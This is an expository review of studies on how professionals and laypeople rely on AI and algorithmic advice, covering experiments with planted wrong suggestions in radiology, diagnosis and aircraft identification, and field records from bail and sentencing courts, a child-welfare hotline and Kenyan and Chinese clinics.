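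How an AI's output is presented can affect people's reliance on it more than their stated preference for their own judgment does. In the first experiment on adjustable forecasts, 68% of the people who had to accept or reject the model as a whole rejected it. Another randomly assigned group saw the model's forecast for each student before entering their own, and could use it as much as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing it.

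## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

To test whether people can tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to show them both. They collect cases with known answers, choose which ones will come with wrong advice, and record whether participants follow the advice in each case. They may take the advice from a real model, selecting which of its mistakes to include, or write it themselves and tell participants that an AI produced it. They can then count over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) separately.

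It is harder to measure how much harm the wrong advice does, because this requires a comparison with people's unaided performance. Suppose radiologists classify 60% of a set of scans correctly without help, 80% when a program suggests the right answer and 30% when it suggests a wrong one. A researcher who measures only the last two figures finds a gap of 50 points, but can't tell that right advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 30. If the right and wrong suggestions also concern different scans, some of the gap may arise because one set is harder to classify.

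### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
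|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns describe different mammograms, so the table doesn't show that wrong suggestions turned 60% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings from right to wrong. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with readings done without AI. But the wrong suggestions clearly influenced people. When a suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups to follow it.

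The first column also shows under-reliance. A radiologist who gives a wrong rating when the suggestion is right must have rejected the suggestion, so all three groups rejected 18–20% of right suggestions. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and a very experienced one about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

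*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine readers assessed 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced. The groups are small, but the AI must have caused most of the change among inexperienced readers, because the same people read the same scans.

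An AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. Some readers may therefore never have weighed the AI's verdict against their own, because they hadn't looked closely enough to form one.

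Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used a different method to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. With the help of GPT-4 Turbo, they wrote two versions of each of 15 fictional breast-imaging reports. One version gave an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed with expert opinion, and the other gave an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Twenty doctors training in radiology each saw one version of every case and recommended what to do next.

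The ten early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was good and 45.3% when it was misleading. For cancers, their accuracy was 92% with good estimates and 48% with misleading ones. The ten advanced residents were almost unaffected, choosing correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, where even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. The results may differ partly because the residents read descriptions of findings that a radiologist would have to spot in an image. A well-trained resident can see that an AI's percentage doesn't fit the description of a suspicious mass. The misleading estimates were also far off, which made them easier to catch. Experience probably helps most when people can check the advice against something they can see clearly.

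### Physicians with faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

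The physicians with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases they affected, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It would be larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

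The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained physicians, so the training may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

A physician can also give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without following it, because the same case may mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant analysed every consultation, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only some of them. The researchers did not plant the assistant's mistakes.

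When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. About two-thirds of the matching diagnoses that look like over-reliance might have happened without the AI. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

The assistant helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations when suggestions were visible and 62.3% when they were not. The benefit for the first-listed diagnosis was smaller and uncertain. At least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, but independent physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from assisted consultations.

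### Right advice that people reject

Radiologists can also make too little use of an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's probabilities did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI's information less weight, relative to their own, than an ideal reasoner would.

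The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between their own reading and the AI's. Suppose disease and no disease are equally likely at first, and a radiologist and an AI each find that the X-ray favours disease by 4 to 1. If their readings are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if both reacted to the same shadow, the second reading adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 80%. A radiologist who ignores this becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

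A study of physicians using a language model provides similar evidence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. The two groups scored 76% and 74% respectively, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The physicians with access evidently got little of the benefit GPT-4 could offer. Because they had access to the model rather than being shown its answer to every case, they may have asked it the wrong questions as well as rejected good answers.

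*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports what look like opposite errors in experts and laypeople. The models in the study first detect named signs, such as scale on the skin, and then use them to make a prediction. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images of skin conditions. The model was right on 70% of the images, and the doctors agreed with its initial prediction 77.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They agreed with it about 77% of the time, although one version of the model was 98.9% accurate in tests and the other 81.3%.

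The doctors got 78.3% of the images right, more than the model did, although they may seem to have trusted it too much. If each image had only two possible answers, these figures imply that they followed about 90% of its right predictions and half of its wrong ones. Some doctors also adjusted the model's settings to see how its prediction would change. On the images where they did this, they agreed with its initial prediction only 65.6% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the doctors who did this were about as accurate overall as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%).

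The evidence of under-reliance is better for the blackjack players. Those with the more accurate model agreed with it 80% of the time. If it was as accurate during play as in tests, nearly all of the model's moves that they rejected were right, according to the strategy guide the researchers used as the standard. Some players may have had their own strategy, and they were playing only for points.

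### Army cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

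In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between participants.

The researchers attribute the difference between the cadets and the public at least partly to military education, but the comparison can't establish this because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets also took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. In addition, the cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so those two measures don't capture whatever caused it.

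Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. But they seem to have included every trial with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, there should be about 1,560 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 they analysed. If they did include the trials with agreement, someone who identified the plane correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected right advice, so the 45% wouldn't measure under-reliance.

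### Stated accuracy, experience and confidence

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the accuracy that laypeople were told a model had and the accuracy they observed. Participants made predictions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded how often they changed their answers to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy. In later experiments, observed accuracy has often mattered more than stated accuracy, according to Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*.

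A description without figures can also affect reliance. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while members of the public did so in 11.7% and 11.4%. The researchers see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible in general, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right than the one described as still in testing.

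Ventura and colleagues compared the effects of introductory information and experience on trust in a study of 418 UK adults. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Some had first seen examples of confident or uncertain predictions. Others had seen these examples and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a great deal. Each participant received one of five packages of cases, which differed in how accurate the AI was. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy but didn't diagnose the lesions themselves, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

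The researchers concluded that the package of cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The difference was small for the trust ratings themselves, where the package explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. It was much larger for calibration, the distance between a person's rating and the AI's measured performance, where the package explained 30.6% and the introduction 3.2%.

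The way calibration is measured partly produces this result. Suppose everybody rates their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they see. If the AI is right on 70% of one package and 50% of another, people with the first package look perfectly calibrated and people with the second look off by 20 points. The package then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody has told good predictions from bad ones.

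Participants' calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because they never learned which lesions were really melanomas. People can learn from experience how accurate an AI is only if they find out the true answers or can work them out themselves.

An AI can also show its confidence in each prediction. In principle this is more useful than an overall accuracy figure, because it suggests which predictions to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. If a person and the AI find the same cases difficult, a low confidence score leads her to rely on her own judgment when she is also likely to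 be wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a display for physicians who use a language model. According to the trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, the display shows both the model's general accuracy and a colour indicating its confidence in each recommendation. The aim is to get physicians to check the less certain recommendations more carefully.

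Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's confidence in themselves influenced whether they accepted an AI's suggestions more than their confidence in the AI did. Relying on self-confidence is useful if people know when they are likely to be right. The advanced residents in the breast-imaging experiment seem to have known this. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when the estimate was good and 1 when it was misleading. For early-stage residents the medians were 4 and 3, so they noticed that something was wrong but were much less sure of it.

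### Telling people to be sceptical

An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes, as many chatbots do. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a strong version of such a warning on 131 people. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They first did the task alone, and in a later session judged similar or identical images with supposed AI advice. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in three steps to about 45%, and then returned to 90%.

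The researchers told all participants that the AI had performed very well in a test but could make errors. They also told one group that some errors might be obvious, that human intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that participants should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The researchers measured performance with d′, a measure of how well a person tells two categories apart. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. With AI advice, average d′ rose by 0.89 in the group with neutral instructions and by 0.85 in the sceptical group. This difference is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the warning's overall effect may have been close to zero.

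The warning seems to have made people slightly less willing to use good advice without reliably protecting them from bad advice. The sceptical group gained 0.13 less from right advice, and the 95% range for this difference excluded zero. They also lost 0.07 less from wrong advice, but the range for that difference included zero. The results varied between versions of the experiment, with the sceptical group doing better when people sorted shapes in the laboratory and worse when they sorted them online.

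A general warning doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong. It can change how often people follow the AI, but it can't directly reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Participants could partly tell right advice from wrong without the warning's help. Across both groups, they accepted 85.5% of right advice and 45.2% of wrong advice.

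More specific warnings might work better. In the skin-lesion study, information about the effects of rotating or blurring an image changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with giving no examples. But the effect was inconsistent across measures, and it disappeared from the general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for people's initial trust. Ventura and colleagues also cite evidence that making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance.

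### Error rates, stakes and expectations

Researchers usually make the AI's errors more common than they would be in practice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. In the experiments with residents and with cadets, about half of the advice was wrong. Furby and colleagues' skin model was right on 88.5% of its test images, but on only 70% of those they showed to doctors.

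A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may follow a larger share of them. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When mistakes are rare, people may stop looking for them. An experiment could therefore underestimate the share of wrong suggestions that people would follow from a very good AI, so researchers can't simply multiply the experimental share by the AI's real error rate in a hospital.

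Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. An experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case that a person working alone would almost certainly get right. The simulated consultations in Spain suggest that a real AI's mistakes are often on cases that are difficult for people too. Over-reliance does less damage on these cases, because the person might have made the same mistake anyway, but the AI's mistake is also harder to detect.

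Participants in most of these experiments had little to gain or lose from their answers. The cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Peters and Scharlau paid a €40 bonus to the three best participants. A doctor with a real patient has a stronger reason to check the AI's prediction but may have less time, so we can't assume that higher stakes would reduce over-reliance.

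Participants also have reasons to believe that the AI works. A radiologist who volunteers for a study may assume that the researchers chose a decent system, and ten right suggestions in a row would support that belief. Peters and Scharlau told their participants that the AI was very good. Participants who followed its advice were then partly trusting the researchers, which is reasonable even when it leads to errors. Someone who chooses a chatbot herself, with no such assurance, may be more cautious.

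### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

If a question has two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gains a right answer and rejecting a right prediction loses one. People therefore do better than the AI alone only if more than half of the predictions they reject are wrong. It is possible to calculate this share for three experiments, including the one by Mishra and colleagues on used-car prices:

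| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Share of rejected predictions that were wrong | People's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 75% | 32% | 64% |
| Peters and Scharlau, shapes and pictures | 80% | 49% | 79% |
| Furby and colleagues, doctors and skin images | 70% | about 69% | 78% |

The doctors improved on the AI because they usually had a good reason to reject its predictions. The people judging shapes and pictures rejected 3,147 wrong predictions and 3,266 right ones, so the effects of their rejections almost cancelled out.

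This test becomes harder to pass as the AI improves. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 42 times, and the AI is right in 36 of those disagreements. If she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she loses 18 right answers and gains 3 compared with always following the AI. To do better than the AI, she would need to pick out the 6 cases in which she is right while making very few mistakes.

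*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People with AI still did better on average than people without it.

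Those experiments used AI systems that are now several years old. Current models are more accurate than people at many more tasks, so if people still reject AI predictions in the same way, people using an AI would more often do worse than the AI alone. But an average over old experiments can't show whether people still reject predictions that way.

The more recent review by Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, covers only medicine and mostly compares doctors who use AI with doctors who do not. He found good evidence from randomised trials that AI helps doctors detect abnormalities in mammograms and during colonoscopy. He found no such benefit for open-ended diagnosis, but that conclusion depends on a single trial by Goh and colleagues. In an experiment that Cusacovich and colleagues published a month after his search ended, physicians did make better diagnoses with AI. The assistant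 displayed its suggestions throughout the consultation, so physicians did not have to decide when to ask for them.

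## Records of professionals using AI predictions at work

Courts, public agencies and clinics often keep records of what an AI recommended and what their staff then did. Researchers can use these records to study people whose decisions affect a real defendant, child or patient, and sometimes their own careers. Unlike in an experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, though, the right answer is often unknown. For example, a court may never find out whether a judge was right to reject a recommendation.

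The courts in these records used simple scoring systems that add up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, while the clinics used language models.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that gave points for facts associated with reoffending. Being under 30 added 13 points, for example, and five or more previous terms in jail or prison added nine. People who scored below a cutoff were recommended for a lighter alternative, such as probation instead of jail, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

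In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges followed 44% of an algorithm's recommendations to give lighter sentences to offenders who scored below a cutoff. Offenders just above the cutoff, who had nearly the same scores but no recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendations did influence judges, but probably less than the 44% suggests, since judges would have given some of the offenders below the cutoff a lighter sentence anyway.

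The researchers also compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders who were not eligible for a score to account for other trends. The share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison stayed the same, and reoffending did not fall. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores but harsher towards people with high ones, as if they took the lack of a recommendation as a warning. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again report no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

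One reason is that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The researchers estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A judge who decides not to incarcerate a 20-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend, so we can't assume that she gave the prediction too little weight.

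### The selective-labels problem

Bail decisions have a narrower purpose, so errors are easier to define. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the eastern United States where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

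To evaluate these overrides, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would do if released. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, court records show whether that person missed a court date or was arrested. But when she detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what he would have done. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or label, exists only for defendants the judge released.

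In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same people.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's choice | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | 9 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | 3 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 defendants the judge releases, 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also release 80, including the 9 in the top row who commit misconduct and all ten people in the third row. Its misconduct rate would range from 11% if none of those ten committed misconduct to 24% if they all did. The algorithm does better than the judge if fewer than three of the ten would commit misconduct and worse if more than three would, but the records contain no information about how these ten people would behave on release.

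Using the behaviour of released defendants with the same scores to estimate what the ten would have done would be unfair to a good judge. She may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, and they would then be more dangerous than other people with their scores. The estimate would be sound if she detained them for irrelevant reasons, but the researcher is trying to find out whether her reasons were relevant. In the real data, Angelova and colleagues calculated that between 0% and 98% of judges could be doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

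They narrowed this range by using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, and the lenient judges' cases provide information about the kind of people whom strict judges detained. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores up to some cutoff. If one judge released nearly all of those she saw, their misconduct rate is a good estimate for the whole group. Where no judge was quite so lenient, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.
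2. Repeat this for many cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate for any share of defendants it might release.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge could have less misconduct among the people she released just because she released only the safest, even if she was no better at predicting it.

### Judges who improved on the algorithm

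On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's decisions would have at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These figures depend on how the researchers extended the line, but they got similar results with several methods, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Stevenson and Doleac had suggested that judges might look like poor predictors of risk at bail hearings because they are reluctant to lock up young people. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern within age groups, so this reluctance is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

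The more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Judges saw a report that included the defendant's address, details of the charges and any concerns a court officer had noted. Less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's concerns, which predict more.

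The researchers also asked judges to rank the factors they consider when setting money bail. The more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), less accurate judges also became stricter after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, though that arrest was not evidence of those defendants' risk.

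### Blame, elections and indifference

A judge may follow a recommendation because it protects her from blame, whether or not she believes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright explained that a recommendation may reduce judges' liability for mistakes. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that if someone they release commits another crime, they can point to that person's low score.

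Elections provide further evidence that judges respond to more than the information in a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so judges' greater reliance on recommendations when their own stakes were higher did not noticeably improve results.

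*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's algorithmic risk tool for sentencing. They described it as "useless" and "a waste of time".

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions close to those of a laboratory experiment in which people receive wrong advice. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without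 investigating.

The county later discovered that faulty database queries had fed zeros into some calculations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers excluded cases in which workers had no choice and analysed the remaining 11,802 reports.

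Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they shifted towards reports with high scores. Of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before and 71% after.

Workers also seemed to notice many of the wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited. Workers were also less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong, investigating 57% of the reports that had it by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that had it.

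The 57% figure doesn't establish that workers over-relied on the tool in those cases. Some of the reports may have had a correct score just below the threshold, and in others the caller may have described something alarming. The correct score is also only a prediction. When nobody investigated a report, the county doesn't know what an investigator would have found, which is the selective-labels problem again.

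De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers could compensate for the fault. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so workers who joined later might not compensate as well. The tool did not explain its scores. If it had displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the wrong zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

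### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during visits. The tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red alert for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decisions unchanged.

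*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in the background without displaying anything, so the researchers could see how often clinicians resolved a problem without being alerted to it.

At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, and slow software delayed the alerts, so an unresolved alert did not always mean the clinician distrusted it. Penda fixed the delays, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at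 40% among those who couldn't.

Clinicians could have lowered this rate by writing whatever met the AI's criteria, so the researchers asked outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, to assess a sample of the notes. In notes from after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

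An unresolved alert was a useful but imperfect warning of a mistake. Across both groups, the physicians found a serious diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis alert was still red at the end, compared with 21% where it was green. Their assessments were also far from certain, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a later randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but its uncertainty range included no effect.

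An expert panel in this trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and clinicians' responses to them. The panel rated 91.8% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, those 716 must include at least 521 of the 805 cases in which they followed it partly or not at all.

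This is stronger evidence of under-reliance than a raw override rate, because the experts judged both the advice and the clinician's response to it. But they worked from written records, while the clinician had met the patient and may have known something she didn't write down.

### A chatbot that briefs the specialist

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4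 minutes when they had not used it.

If specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, their notes should have differed from those on other patients. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference when they compared history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They describe this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

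The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Many specialists left parts of their notes blank, and a change in reasoning may not show up in a short note. In a later comparison, the notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%, with no diagnosis recorded in the rest. When specialists wrote down a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. The similarity between the two sets of notes suggests that they may have reached most of these diagnoses independently. But 72 of the 111 specialists said that the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 valued its suggested diagnoses, so it may have influenced some cases without changing the overall pattern.

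### How to read an override rate

The share of recommendations that professionals reject differs a great deal between these workplaces, and even between two kinds of advice from the same algorithm:

| Setting | Advice | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bail hearings, US city | Release | 12% |
| Bail hearings, US city | Detain | 54% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Lighter alternative | 56% |
| Child-welfare hotline | Investigate (mandatory label) | 34% |
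| Penda trial | Red alert | 23%, and another 57% followed only in part |

A low override rate can mean that the advice is good, that people have no time to check it, or that they defer to it. Like an agreement rate, an override rate doesn't show whether the recommendations people rejected were the wrong ones. It also depends on how much trouble it is to disagree, for example whether people have to ask a supervisor first.

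A high rate of disregarding predictions doesn't prove that people are stubborn either. They may have information that isn't in the model, as the hotline workers did, or an aim that the model doesn't account for, as the judges in Virginia did. Some of Penda's clinicians received the alert too late to act on it.

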